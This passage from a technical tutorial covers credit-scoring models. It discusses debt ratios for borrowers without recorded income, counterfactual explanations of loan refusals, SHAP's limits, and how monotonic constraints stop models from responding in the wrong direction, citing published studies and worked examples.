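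The tutorial adjusts the debt-to-income ratio by rules of thumb, which introduces small errors. For 20 percent more income, it cuts the ratio by 15 percent, where exact division gives 16.7. For the combined scenario, it cuts the ratio by 20 percent, though its separate cuts for the loan and the income would compound to 23.5. A larger problem is that the forest ranks credit repair as the least effective of the three single actions, while it is the most effective under the formula that generated the synthetic defaults, which the tutorial prints. Credit repair lowers that formula's log-odds by 1.37, against 0.57 for the smaller loan and 0.53 for the higher income. The scenario results therefore describe the forest accurately but are misleading about the borrowers it was trained on.

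### A debt ratio without an income

In the Give Me Some Credit data, 29,731 borrowers have a debt ratio but no recorded income. OpenML's data dictionary does not explain what the debt ratio column holds for them. It most likely holds their monthly payments, so that someone paying 1,500 dollars a month has a "ratio" of 1,500. Comparing the column for borrowers with and without recorded income would test this, because ordinary ratios should mostly be below 1, while raw payments would be in the hundreds or thousands.

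If that reading is right, the left part of a curve of risk against the debt ratio describes people with more or less of their income committed, while the far right part describes almost entirely people whose income is blank. An analyst who places 20 grid values at quantiles would put about four of them in the far right part.

The two groups also default at different rates. *A Descriptive Study of Variable Discretization and Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression* (2018) reports a default rate of 6.68 percent for all 150,000 borrowers and 6.95 percent after removing incomplete rows, implying a rate of about 5.6 percent in the removed rows. In the training data of Poretschkin and Naeven, 5.48 percent of the 20,723 borrowers without an income defaulted, compared with 8.80 percent of those earning up to 2,692 a month and 5.38 percent of those earning between 7,059 and 9,900.

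A flexible model fitted to this data would produce a risk curve that rises over ordinary ratios and then drops, as if extreme debt made people safer. The error would be harder to see in a logistic regression with a single straight-line term. The log-odds of the two groups differ by about 0.23. If the fitted line had to cover that difference over a distance of 1,500, its slope would be about −0.00015, and doubling a real applicant's ratio from 0.3 to 0.6 would barely change the predicted risk. The analyst would see a flat curve and might conclude that debt doesn't matter.

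The 2018 study treats the blanks as random, partly because the rate for complete rows, 6.95 percent, is so close to the 6.68 percent for all rows. But complete rows make up four fifths of all rows, so this comparison hides the difference between complete and incomplete rows. The rate for incomplete rows is 5.6 percent, and the gap between that and 6.95 percent is almost nine times its standard error, far too large for chance.

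The simplest way to handle blank incomes is to delete the rows, as *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) does. This cleans up the debt-ratio curve but leaves the model with no data on applicants who state no income. Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards give blank incomes a separate band, which works well for the income column. But the debt-ratio column has no blanks, so nothing in it marks the rows that need the same treatment.

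Filling in the missing incomes can make matters worse. *Improving Machine Learning Performance in Credit Scoring* (Ichim and Issa, 2025) predicts them from the other columns and adds new inputs, including one called "Monthly Debt", but doesn't give its formula. If Monthly Debt is the debt ratio times income, a borrower with a recorded ratio of 1,500 and a filled-in monthly income of $5,000 would owe $7.5 million a month. The paper's best model reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest in its comparison with earlier work, so its performance would not have exposed such an error.

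*Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) presents a cleaner option, a model that adds up one curve per input and switches to different curves when a particular input is blank. In the Give Me Some Credit data, such a model could use one debt-ratio curve for borrowers with a recorded income and another for those without. An analyst could then vary the ratio within either group, and would know not to move an applicant from one group to the other.

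### When the income curve is flat

Income can also matter to predictions when its own curve is flat. Remove the separate income term from the running example and choose the constant so that the refused applicant's risk stays at 0.214:

log-odds = −2.8 + 3 × (debt / income)

With the debt-to-income ratio held at 0.5, the predicted risk is 0.214 at every income. When the ratio is recalculated for each income, the predicted risk falls to 0.142, below the cut-off, at an income of 60. The ratio can be updated this way because its formula includes income. In other cases, inputs vary with income in the data but aren't calculated from it, so there is no formula to update them.

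Sai Srikar Boddupalli's 2026 study *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* measured such links in 1,344,936 completed LendingClub loans issued between 2007 and 2018. It divided borrowers into those earning under 50,000 dollars a year, between 50,000 and 100,000, and more than 100,000. The study measured recall, the share of defaulters whom the model flags as likely to default. Boddupalli trained boosted trees on 11 inputs, then again without income, and a third time without income or the interest rate.

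| Inputs left out | Recall, low income | Recall, middle income | Recall, high income | Gap, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 16.9 points |
| Income | 68.8% | 67.5% | 61.4% | 7.5 points |
| Income and interest rate | 62.8% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 3.6 points |

The second version of the model no longer takes income as an input, so editing an applicant's income would not change its prediction. It still missed more defaulters among high earners than among low earners. Boddupalli used SHAP, which divides a single prediction into a contribution from each input, to examine the high-earning defaulters the model had missed on new loans. The interest rate lowered their predicted risk the most, with an average contribution of −0.355, followed by the debt-to-income ratio at −0.092.

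The interest rate has this effect because it already reflects a judgment of the borrower. Among borrowers who later defaulted, the median rate was 14.49 percent for high earners and 15.31 percent for low earners. Boddupalli attributes the rates to human underwriters, but the argument holds as long as whoever or whatever set them considered income or something correlated with it. A model trained on the rates reproduces part of that judgment.

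The remaining gap was 2.6 points on loans held back for testing. It persisted in a logistic regression, so it isn't specific to tree-based models. Boddupalli traces it mainly to loan size, which rises with income (rank correlation 0.48), and to home ownership. Some of the gap may not be an error, though. If high earners default less often, a well-calibrated model gives them lower risks, so a larger share of those who do default will fall below any fixed threshold.

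The interest rate is another input that depends on income and debt. If an applicant's income rises and the rate stays fixed, the result doesn't reflect any lower rate the lender would have offered. A lender that sets the rate by formula can recompute it, but one that buys loans from a platform usually can't.

The third version of the model also kept the debt-to-income ratio, so some of the last few points of the gap may come from income, which is the ratio's denominator. Training a fourth version without the ratio would show how much.

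## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

The refused applicant would qualify with an income of 48.5 or a debt of 14.2, or with many combinations of smaller changes to both. The accepted version of the application that differs least from the original is called a counterfactual explanation. Finding it by computer requires a measure of how much two applications differ.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by describing the smallest change that would reverse it. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered one at £45,000. This holds only if everything else in the application stays the same. The applicant learns one change that would have been enough, but nothing about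 the model's formula. Wachter and colleagues see leaving out the formula as an advantage, since even the small neural network in one of their experiments had 941 weights, far too many to explain to a layperson.

### Distance and target

To make changes in income and debt comparable, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it varies among applicants, and add up the results:

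d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |original value − new value| / MAD of that input

Suppose five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 55 and 100. The median is 40, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 15 and 60. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 15, so a raise of 15 counts as one unit. If the top earner made 1,000 instead of 100, the MAD would still be 15, while the standard deviation would rise from 28 to 386.

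For inputs such as late payments, more than half of borrowers often have the same value, zero. The MAD is then also zero, and because the formula divides by the MAD, software needs a substitute, such as the input's range.

The full objective adds a term for the decision. If x is the original application, x′ the altered copy, f(x′) the copy's predicted risk and y′ the target risk, the computer looks for the x′ that minimises

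λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the predicted risk is close enough to the target.

In the running example, suppose the target is 0.15, the income scale is 15 and the debt scale is 10. With λ at 1, the best copy is the unchanged application, because the squared gap is only 0.004 and any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the squared gap. This remains true until λ reaches about 54. With λ at 1,000, the best copy has an income of 47.6 and a predicted risk of 0.155, so the lender would still refuse it. Larger values of λ bring the risk closer to 0.15, but never down to it. The analyst should therefore aim slightly below the cut-off, say at 0.149, and score the final copy to confirm that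 the lender would accept it.

### How the yardstick changes the answer

The table compares three accepted versions of the application under two debt scales. The income scale is 15 in both.

| Version | Income | Debt | Distance, debt scale 10 | Distance, debt scale 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 48.5 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lower debt | 40 | 14.2 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Both | 45 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

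Raising income is the slightly smaller change at a debt scale of 10, but cutting debt becomes smaller above about 10.2 and is clearly smaller at 12. Because the scales come from the lender's data, two lenders with the same model but different customers could give the same applicant different advice.

The nearest accepted version also depends on how the distance combines the changes. Adding up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues do, tends to produce answers that change few inputs. Here, the nearest accepted version changes only one input with either debt scale. Squaring the scaled changes before adding them gives two moderate changes a smaller distance than one large one. With a debt scale of 10, the nearest version then has an income of about 44.5 and a debt of about 17.1.

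Wachter and colleagues tested this on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-test score and race. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39. With squared, unscaled changes, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the test score barely changed, because grade averages span a much narrower range than test scores. With MAD scaling, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the test score fell to 34. For another student, the unscaled distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

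An input that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still affect the model's predictions. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for the two black students in the results table included a change of race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though the network was the same. Likewise, with a debt scale of 12, the counterfactual for the refused applicant changes only debt, although income also matters in the running example's formula.

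### Searching smooth models and trees

If the model is smooth, as neural networks and logistic regressions are, the computer can calculate how the objective changes with each input and adjust the inputs step by step to lower it. Wachter and colleagues searched with ADAM, an algorithm also used to train neural networks. Such a search can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The running example has two low points, one that changes only income and one that changes only debt. The worse one can still be worth reporting as an alternative.

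Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a software package with ten search methods, eight of which follow slopes in this way. Their λ multiplies the distance, so raising it keeps the answer closer to the original, the opposite of its effect in the formula above. Anyone copying settings between programs needs to check which convention each one uses.

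A decision tree's prediction is flat between thresholds, so slopes can't guide the search. But the prediction changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so the computer only has to try values just past each one. If a boosted model has 50 thresholds for income and 50 for debt, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations of intervals, and a computer can score one application in each. With ten such inputs there would be about 10¹⁷ combinations, so the search needs shortcuts.

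FeatureTweak, a method in the package for tree-based models, searches each tree for paths to a favourable prediction. It changes the inputs just enough to follow each path, checks whether the whole set of trees now gives the other decision, and keeps the smallest change that works. GrowingSpheres, also in the package, needs only the model's predictions. It searches a gradually widening area around the original application until it finds versions with the other decision.

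If any of these searches treated the debt-to-income ratio as a separate field, it could lower the ratio in the running example from 0.5 to 0.355 without changing income or debt, which no borrower can do.

### Exact answers for scorecards

A scorecard has only a few bands per input, so a solver can find the best change and prove that no other is better. Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, writes the search as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each combination of input and band has a variable that is 1 if the applicant moves to that band and 0 otherwise. The constraints allow at most one new band per input, limit how many inputs change, fix the inputs that applicants cannot change and require the new total score to fall on the accepted side of the cutoff.

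The objective combines distance from the original application with a term that rewards resemblance to the data. Distance is the difference between the bands' weights of evidence, so two bands with similar default rates count as close even if the amounts they cover are far apart.

Navas-Palencia built a scorecard with 12 inputs from the HELOC home-equity data and took a borrower with a predicted risk of 0.742. The cut-off was 0.5. The solver found each of these answers in half a second or less:

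| Changes allowed | Answer | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of accounts never paid late rises from 83 to at least 97.5 percent | 0.484 |
| 2 | That share rises to 91.5–95.5 percent; months since the last credit inquiry rise from 0 to 1.5–10.5 | 0.436 |
| 3 | The same share; months since inquiry rise to 0.5–1.5; heavily used cards fall from 2 to 1 | 0.478 |
| 4 | The same three changes; revolving debt rises from 28 percent of the credit limit to 31.5–37.5 | 0.489 |

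The fourth change increases the borrower's card debt and raises the predicted risk from 0.478 to 0.489. The solver added it because it made the application more typical of the data while keeping the risk below the cut-off. A refused borrower who followed the last row as advice would take on more debt. An analyst can catch this by undoing each change separately and checking whether the lender would still accept the application.

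### Limits on what may change

Some inputs cannot change at all, and others can change in only one direction. In the package by Altmeyer and colleagues, the user can allow each input to move both ways, only up, only down or not at all. They tried the package on the Give Me Some Credit data with a neural network and ten people the model would refuse, and set age so that it could not fall. Most of the resulting counterfactuals raised both income and age, and although people do get older, a higher age is not useful advice.

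Limits can also leave no possible answer. Suppose the refused applicant in the running example can earn at most 42 and pay off at most 4 of the debt. The lowest predicted risk the applicant can reach is 0.155, so the lender still refuses. A downhill search would stop without finding an answer, but the integer programme can prove that none exists. On a census data set, Navas-Palencia's solver took 0.1 seconds to show that no set of three answers met all the constraints, which included a limit of two changes per answer.

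Applicants often benefit from seeing more than one counterfactual, because the nearest may require a change they cannot make. Wachter and colleagues suggest reporting several of the local minima found by starting the search from different random points. Navas-Palencia adds constraints that force the counterfactuals to differ, either in which inputs they change or in the new values.

However, requiring the answers to differ from one another can add unnecessary changes. One of three answers for the HELOC borrower has at least 97.5 percent of accounts never late and one fewer heavily used card, although the first change alone is enough to reverse the decision.

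### Refused and accepted home-equity applicants

Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the formula from Wachter and colleagues to 9,870 HELOC records with 22 inputs. In their opening example, the lender would have approved an applicant's loan if the applicant's income had been $35,000 instead of $30,000 and their balance $400 instead of $200. HELOC has no income field, so the example shows the form of such an explanation and is not an experimental result.

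They trained four models and searched with the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which compares the objective at several points, repeatedly replaces the worst point and needs no slopes. They also tried two ways of weighting the distance. One favoured changes to inputs that separate good borrowers from bad ones across the whole data set. The other drew its weights from similar applicants who had received the desired decision. They generated explanations for 5,000 applications and counted how many inputs each explanation changed:

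| Model | Accuracy | Inputs changed, MAD distance | Inputs changed, importance weights | Inputs changed, similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 0.71 | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

Mc Grath and colleagues report that importance weights made the explanations 11.2 percent smaller on average. The reduction was about 19 percent for logistic regression and the support vector machine but under 1 percent for boosted trees. The choice of model affected size far more than the weights did. An explanation of the neural network changed about six times as many inputs as one of the boosted trees, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Mc Grath and colleagues assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand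 and leave testing this on people to later work.

Mc Grath and colleagues also explain acceptances, by searching for the nearest version of the application that the model would refuse. For one approved borrower, the model would have refused the application if revolving debt had stood at 55 percent of the credit limit, instalment debt at 93 percent of the original loans and the share of accounts with a balance at 68 percent. They call this a safety margin. The three values describe one combined change, so reaching only one of them might not lead to a refusal.

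The lender would refuse the running example's second applicant, who earns 80 and owes 20, if their income fell below about 48.5 or their debt rose above about 49.7. On the scales of 15 for income and 10 for debt, these changes measure 2.1 and 3.0, while the refused applicant is only 0.57 from acceptance.

### Explaining a refusal by sets of inputs

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, ask which inputs caused the decision instead of how far each must move to reverse it. They replace inputs with reference values, such as averages, and check whether the decision changes. An explanation is a set of inputs whose replacement reverses the decision, when replacing only some of them would not. This second condition excludes unnecessary changes, such as the extra card debt in the scorecard answer.

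Their algorithm starts with single inputs and extends the sets that move the score most. Users can assign a penalty to each input, and the algorithm then prioritizes the sets that move the score most per unit of penalty. An infinite penalty keeps an input out of every explanation.

One study tested this method on 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans with an interest rate of 13 percent. A logistic regression with 12 inputs was trained on 70 percent of the loans, and a simulated lender refused anyone with a predicted risk above 23 percent.

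One refused applicant had asked for $28,000, which was $16,122 more than average, and earned $9,065 less than average. The method found six explanations. Lowering the loan to the average reversed the decision on its own. Raising income to the average was not enough alone, but it worked together with a better credit score, a longer credit history, a lower monthly instalment, or an average revolving balance and utilisation.

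Several of the six overlap. Two differ only in whether they use the lower or upper end of the same credit-score range. The loan amount and the instalment also give nearly the same information, because every loan has the same rate and length. A loan of $28,000 costs about $943 a month and an average one about $400. A scenario that lowers the loan amount but not the instalment describes a loan the platform could not offer.

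Fernández-Loría and colleagues then changed the reference values. They predicted each input from the other 11, using a linear regression fitted to accepted applicants. The $28,000 loan was now only $123 above its predicted value, and the only explanation left was that income was $32,568 below its predicted value. They take this to mean that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. A simpler reason is that the instalment is among the 11 inputs and almost determines the loan amount. The reference values therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the distance in Wachter and colleagues' method.

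The paper mainly argues that such sets explain decisions better than importance scores like SHAP's. To compare them, the researchers applied SHAP to the decision itself (1 for refused, 0 for accepted). For another refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change, and either change alone reversed the decision. SHAP gave each input a score of 0.5. When the researchers made the lender's cut-off 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant needed both changes, but both scores stayed at 0.5.

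The running example uses reference values of 50 for income and 14 for debt. At a cut-off of 0.15, changing either income or debt to its reference value is enough to get the refused applicant accepted, because the predicted risk falls to 0.142 for income and 0.148 for debt. At a cut-off of 0.12, neither change is enough alone, but together they lower the risk to 0.103.

SHAP starts from the reference application, restores the applicant's real values one at a time and averages over both orders. At 0.15, the second value restored causes the refusal, and at 0.12 the first one does. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets a score of 0.5 in both cases. An applicant who sees only the scores cannot tell whether one change would be enough to reverse the refusal.

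SHAP scores for predictions can mislead in another way. In a three-input model invented by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, one input had the highest score because it had a large effect on the prediction, even though changing it could never move the prediction across the cut-off and alter the decision. They acknowledge that these scores were not designed to explain decisions.

### A genetic algorithm and three credit experts

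*Rationalization of Deep Neural Networks in Credit Scoring*, Dastile's 2023 doctoral thesis, reprints a 2022 article with Turgay Celik and Hans Vandierendonck that compared a genetic algorithm with the judgment of credit experts. The algorithm creates a population of altered applications, keeps the best, combines pairs of them, makes random changes and repeats. It looks for the lowest predicted risk within a set distance of the original, so it may not find the nearest accepted version. The distance scales features by their mean absolute deviation instead of their median absolute deviation, which makes the scaling more sensitive to extreme values.

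The researchers explained a random forest trained on German credit data and a neural network trained on HMEQ, a home-equity loan dataset that includes debt-to-income ratio but not income. To keep the explanations short, they let the algorithm change only the inputs most strongly correlated with default.

For one refused HMEQ applicant, the counterfactual lowered the debt-to-income ratio by 32 points but also added one delinquent credit line and three serious negative credit reports. Either the network predicted lower risk for people with worse records, or the algorithm kept random changes that didn't affect the decision. Restoring the original credit record and rescoring the application would show whether the lower ratio was enough to reverse the decision.

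The three experts, each with more than seven years of experience in finance, built their own accepted versions of the same applications using a website that returned the models' predictions. The article reports an overlap between their choices and the algorithm's of 0.17 for the German data and 0.083 for HMEQ, where 1 would be full agreement. The changes it lists suggest more overlap. If a match means that an expert and the algorithm changed the same input, there are 3 of 6 possible matches for the German applicant and 2 of 9 for the HMEQ applicant.

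Two of the experts needed only one change for the HMEQ applicant, while the algorithm made three. One expert raised the age of the oldest credit line by 362 months and the other by 304, which would take the applicant about 30 and 25 years respectively.

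## When the model responds in the wrong direction

Lenders expect predicted risk to fall as income rises and to rise with debt, but a scenario sometimes shows the opposite. This can happen with a flexible model fitted to real data, but not with the running example, because a higher income lowers both terms of its formula and a higher debt raises the ratio. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, measured how often it happens in a model of default among American Express customers. Each test raised one input for one customer, rescored the customer and compared the change in score with the direction of that input's relationship to default in the development data. Without constraints, the model moved the wrong way in 9.1 to 15.2 percent of these tests, depending on which customers and inputs Tan included.

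An analyst who finds that the model responds in the wrong direction should first check that the scenario updated every derived input. If it did, the cause may be thin data, correlated inputs, codes for missing values, or training on accepted applicants only.

### Thin data

In the training data of Poretschkin and Naeven, 8.80 percent of borrowers earning up to 2,692 a month defaulted, against 9.12 percent of those earning between 2,692 and 4,000. A decision tree could split at 2,692 and predict a higher risk just above it. Even with about 14,000 borrowers in each group, the gap of 0.32 percentage points is slightly smaller than its standard error of 0.34. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

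To test whether the reversal is noise, the analyst refits the model on random resamples of the training data and draws the applicant's response curve each time. If the curve rises in some refits and falls in others, the reversal is noise. Refitting on loans from another year is a stricter test, because resamples share the peculiarities of the original data.

### Inputs that stand in for each other

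Suppose a model contains both total debt and card debt, in thousands of euros:

log-odds = −3 + 0.10 × total debt − 0.04 × card debt

Raising the card-debt field by 5 while total debt stays fixed lowers the log-odds of default by 0.2, because the model treats card debt as less risky than other debt. But card debt is part of total debt, so someone who borrows 5 more on a card raises both fields, and the log-odds rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An analyst can check for this by moving the linked inputs together, or by dropping one, refitting the model and seeing whether the other's coefficient changes sign.

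Interactions can also make a model appear to respond in the wrong direction. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, modelled LendingClub loans and found that risk rose with the loan amount and fell with income, as expected. Their plot of the two inputs together seemed to show that small loans to high earners were riskier than large loans to low earners. But SHAP interaction plots normally leave out each input's separate effect, so the total prediction may still be higher for large loans to low earners. Scoring one applicant of each kind would show which one the model rates as riskier.

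### Codes for missing values

In the HELOC data, the missing-value code −7 can mean that the borrower has no late payments to report. One input counts the months since the most recent late payment, so a borrower who has never paid late has −7 there, numerically next to the 0 of someone who has just paid late. A tree that splits this input at 3 months puts both borrowers in the same group. Moving an applicant's last late payment from six months ago to one month ago could then lower the predicted risk.

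To test for this, the analyst refits the model with a separate yes-or-no input for each code. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) does this for all three HELOC codes. If the reversal disappears after the refit, the codes caused it.

### Training only on accepted applicants

A lender sees repayment only for the people it accepted, so its acceptance rules can distort the apparent effect of income. Suppose it accepts every high earner, but accepts low earners only if their credit record is clean.

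| Applicants | Number | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 500 | 20 (4%) | Accept |
| High income, blemished record | 500 | 60 (12%) | Accept |
| Low income, clean record | 500 | 30 (6%) | Accept |
| Low income, blemished record | 500 | 120 (24%) | Refuse |

Among all applicants, 15 percent of low earners and 8 percent of high earners would default. Among accepted applicants, 6 percent of low earners and 8 percent of high earners would default. A model trained on the accepted loans with income as its only input would therefore predict that a higher income raises risk. If the accepted low earners, who have clean records, defaulted at a rate of 8 percent instead of 6, income would seem irrelevant.

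The reversal disappears if the model also has the credit record as an input, because among applicants with clean records, the risk is 6 percent for low earners and 4 percent for high earners. So this kind of error points to information that the lender used but the model lacks, such as a loan officer's impression of the applicant. Even with the record included, the model has no data on the refused group, low earners with blemished records. If it adds the effects of income and credit record on the log-odds scale, it predicts a risk of 17 percent for this group, whose true rate is 24 percent.

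The best test is to look at applicants whom the lender accepted regardless of its rule, such as a small random share let through to learn from. Few lenders can afford many of these. An alternative, known in the industry as reject inference, is to guess how the refused applicants would have repaid and train on those guesses as well. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that this has only modest potential to improve a scorecard, and that correcting for the bias when evaluating a model is more promising. Neither test is possible from the HELOC file alone. According to Chen and colleagues, its borrowers were screened for risk by a rule that FICO did not publish.

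### How monotonic constraints work

A lender can use a monotonic constraint to prevent reversals instead of tracing each one. This training rule lets predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. For boosted trees, the analyst can set a direction for any input, and the software enforces it as it grows each tree.

Under a rule that risk may not rise with income, a tree might split on income at 40. The software calculates a log-odds value for each side, say +0.30 for low earners and −0.10 for high earners. This split is allowed because the higher earners have the lower value. If the values were reversed, the software would reject the split and try another.

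Later splits could still break the rule. If the software next splits both sides on debt, high earners with large debts might get +0.50 and low earners with large debts +0.20, so an applicant with large debts would get a higher predicted risk when their income passed 40. To prevent this, the software takes the midpoint of the first two values, 0.10, and requires every later value to be at least 0.10 on the low-income side and at most 0.10 on the high-income side. High earners with large debts then get 0.10 instead of 0.50. Because every tree follows the rule, their sum does too, and converting log-odds to a probability preserves the order.

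A monotonic constraint can make trees too simple. The XGBoost documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* explains that the boosting library's faster settings try only a limited number of thresholds. If a constraint rules out all of them, the tree stops growing there. Letting the software try more thresholds reduces the problem.

In a neural network, an input reaches the output through many paths, so the usual method restricts the weights. Tan passes each weight through a function that returns only positive numbers, but leaves the constants added to each sum unrestricted. The function inside each unit must also never fall as its input rises. Then, when an input to the network rises, every weighted sum that contains it rises, and every unit's output and the final score rise or stay the same. Tan uses an S-shaped function inside each unit because functions that only bend upwards would limit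 the whole network to upward-bending curves.

An input that should lower risk as it rises, such as income, has to be reversed before it enters the model. Tan's formula for such inputs is max(0, c − x), where x is the input's value and c is a fixed high value taken from the data. With c at 100, an income of 40 enters as 60 and an income of 50 as 50. Any income above 100 enters as 0, so the response curve is flat above that point.

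A looser method adds a penalty during training whenever the network responds in the wrong direction. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, points out that penalties make reversals rarer but don't rule them out, and that the remaining ones are hard to find because they occur for some applicants and not others.

Constraints make scenarios more informative. If a constrained model predicts a risk of 0.214 at an income of 40 and 0.142 at 50, its prediction at 45 must lie between the two.

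Monotonic constraints do not repair the data. In the example of the accepted applicants, a constrained tree with income as its only input could not make the split between 6 and 8 percent and would predict 7.3 percent for everybody. The model would no longer respond in the wrong direction, but it would still show no effect of income, even though the true rates are 15 and 8 percent.

### What constraints cost in accuracy

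Koklev trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five public data sets, using the same splits and range of settings for both versions. The table gives the relative loss of AUC for XGBoost, first when constrained in the expected directions and then with every direction reversed. A loss of 0.2 percent lowers an AUC from 0.860 to 0.858.

| Data | Records | Constrained inputs | AUC lost | AUC lost, directions reversed |
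|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

On the two largest data sets, the constraints barely reduced predictive performance. The largest loss was on the Polish bankruptcy data, where Koklev constrained most of the inputs and had only a moderate number of companies. For the German data, the test set of 300 borrowers is too small to distinguish either loss from zero.

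The reversed constraints show that the expected directions hold in the data as a group. This doesn't confirm each direction separately, because Koklev reversed them all at once and an error in a minor input would go unnoticed.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, while scenario analysis uses the predicted probabilities themselves. Koklev also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). The score worsened by about 13 percent for the Polish companies and hardly changed for LendingClub.

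*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) also compares XGBoost with and without constraints, using LendingClub loans. The constrained model did worse, which the paper attributes to predictions moving towards the mean. The ranking of inputs by importance changed little. When predictions are closer together, differences between scenarios are also smaller, so an analyst who switches to the constrained version should expect the size of the effects to change as well as their direction.

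The loss in performance grows when a lender requires a direction for every input, because some useful inputs don't have one. Tan's score combines how well a model ranks customers with the share of defaulters it places among the riskiest 4 percent. The American Express model scored 0.783 with all 188 inputs and no constraints. Keeping only the 87 inputs with a usable direction, and constraining them all, lowered the score by about 0.014.

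### The Equifax comparison

In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, argue for constraints. The constrained model in their comparison is NeuroDecision, Equifax's own neural network. It restricts the combined effect of each input over all paths through the network to the direction seen in the data.

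One study compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network. Both were trained on 200,000 American consumers to predict serious delinquency on subprime car loans from the same 56 inputs. Raising only the amount past due for one consumer improved the credit score in the unconstrained network, which the study attributes to correlation among the inputs. In NeuroDecision, the same change lowered the score.

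Another comparison used 45,000 customers of a European lender. An XGBoost model reached a Gini coefficient (twice the AUC, minus one) of 0.424 and NeuroDecision reached 0.421, a difference of 0.0015 in AUC. McBurnett and colleagues inferred from SHAP contributions that, for one customer, a high ratio of loan payments to income made the largest positive contribution to the XGBoost score. Lowering the ratio and scoring the customer again would have tested this directly.

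Both examples show that reversals occur in real credit models, and the almost equal accuracy agrees with Koklev's results. But the comparison leaves out an XGBoost model with its constraints switched on, an ordinary setting in free software, so it supports constraints in general more than it supports Equifax's product. The paper also reports that 99.79 percent of the reasons for a low score differed between the two networks. That figure counts a change in the order of the reasons as a difference, and it measures disagreement with NeuroDecision rather than error.

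### Building a model that people can read

Chen and colleagues built a constrained model whose whole calculation fits on a screen. Their two-layer additive risk model won a recognition award in FICO's contest on the HELOC data. It sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, and calculates a separate risk for each. It then converts a weighted sum of the ten risks into a final probability.

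Within a group, the model turns each input into yes-or-no conditions and gives points for each one that is met. For the external risk score, where higher is safer, an applicant gets 0.782 points if the score is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. Every applicant with a valid score also gets −1.094. A score of 33 meets all four conditions and gets 1.799 points in total. A score of 70 meets three and gets 1.017, and a score of 85 meets none and gets −1.094.

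The points for these questions must be zero or positive, so a higher external score can never raise the predicted risk. The weights of the ten groups must also be zero or positive, so the same holds for the final probability. Where no direction is justified, the model uses ordinary bands, whose points can be positive or negative.

Averaged over ten test splits, the model had an AUC of 0.806. XGBoost reached 0.800 with the same yes-or-no inputs and 0.782 with the original ones. A single-layer version of the model reached 0.805, so the grouping makes the model easier to understand but adds almost nothing to accuracy. All these gaps are smaller than the variation between splits, about 0.025, so the results are better evidence that the models are equally accurate than that this one is more accurate.

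Cynthia Rudin, one of the model's creators, argued in a 2019 paper summarised by Koklev that explanations added to a black box can mislead, and that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can interpret directly. In lending, an analyst with a readable model can find a response in the wrong direction by looking at the points, without having to find an applicant and scenario that reveal it.

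McBurnett and colleagues argue that how a lender builds a model matters more than how the lender explains it, and that a constrained network always gives consumers advice that improves their score. A constraint on each affected input is enough to answer an applicant who asks whether paying off debt could hurt their score. But a constraint fixes only the direction of the effect. It doesn't show how large the effect is, where the steps occur or how the input interacts with others, so a reviewer of the whole model still needs many scenarios.

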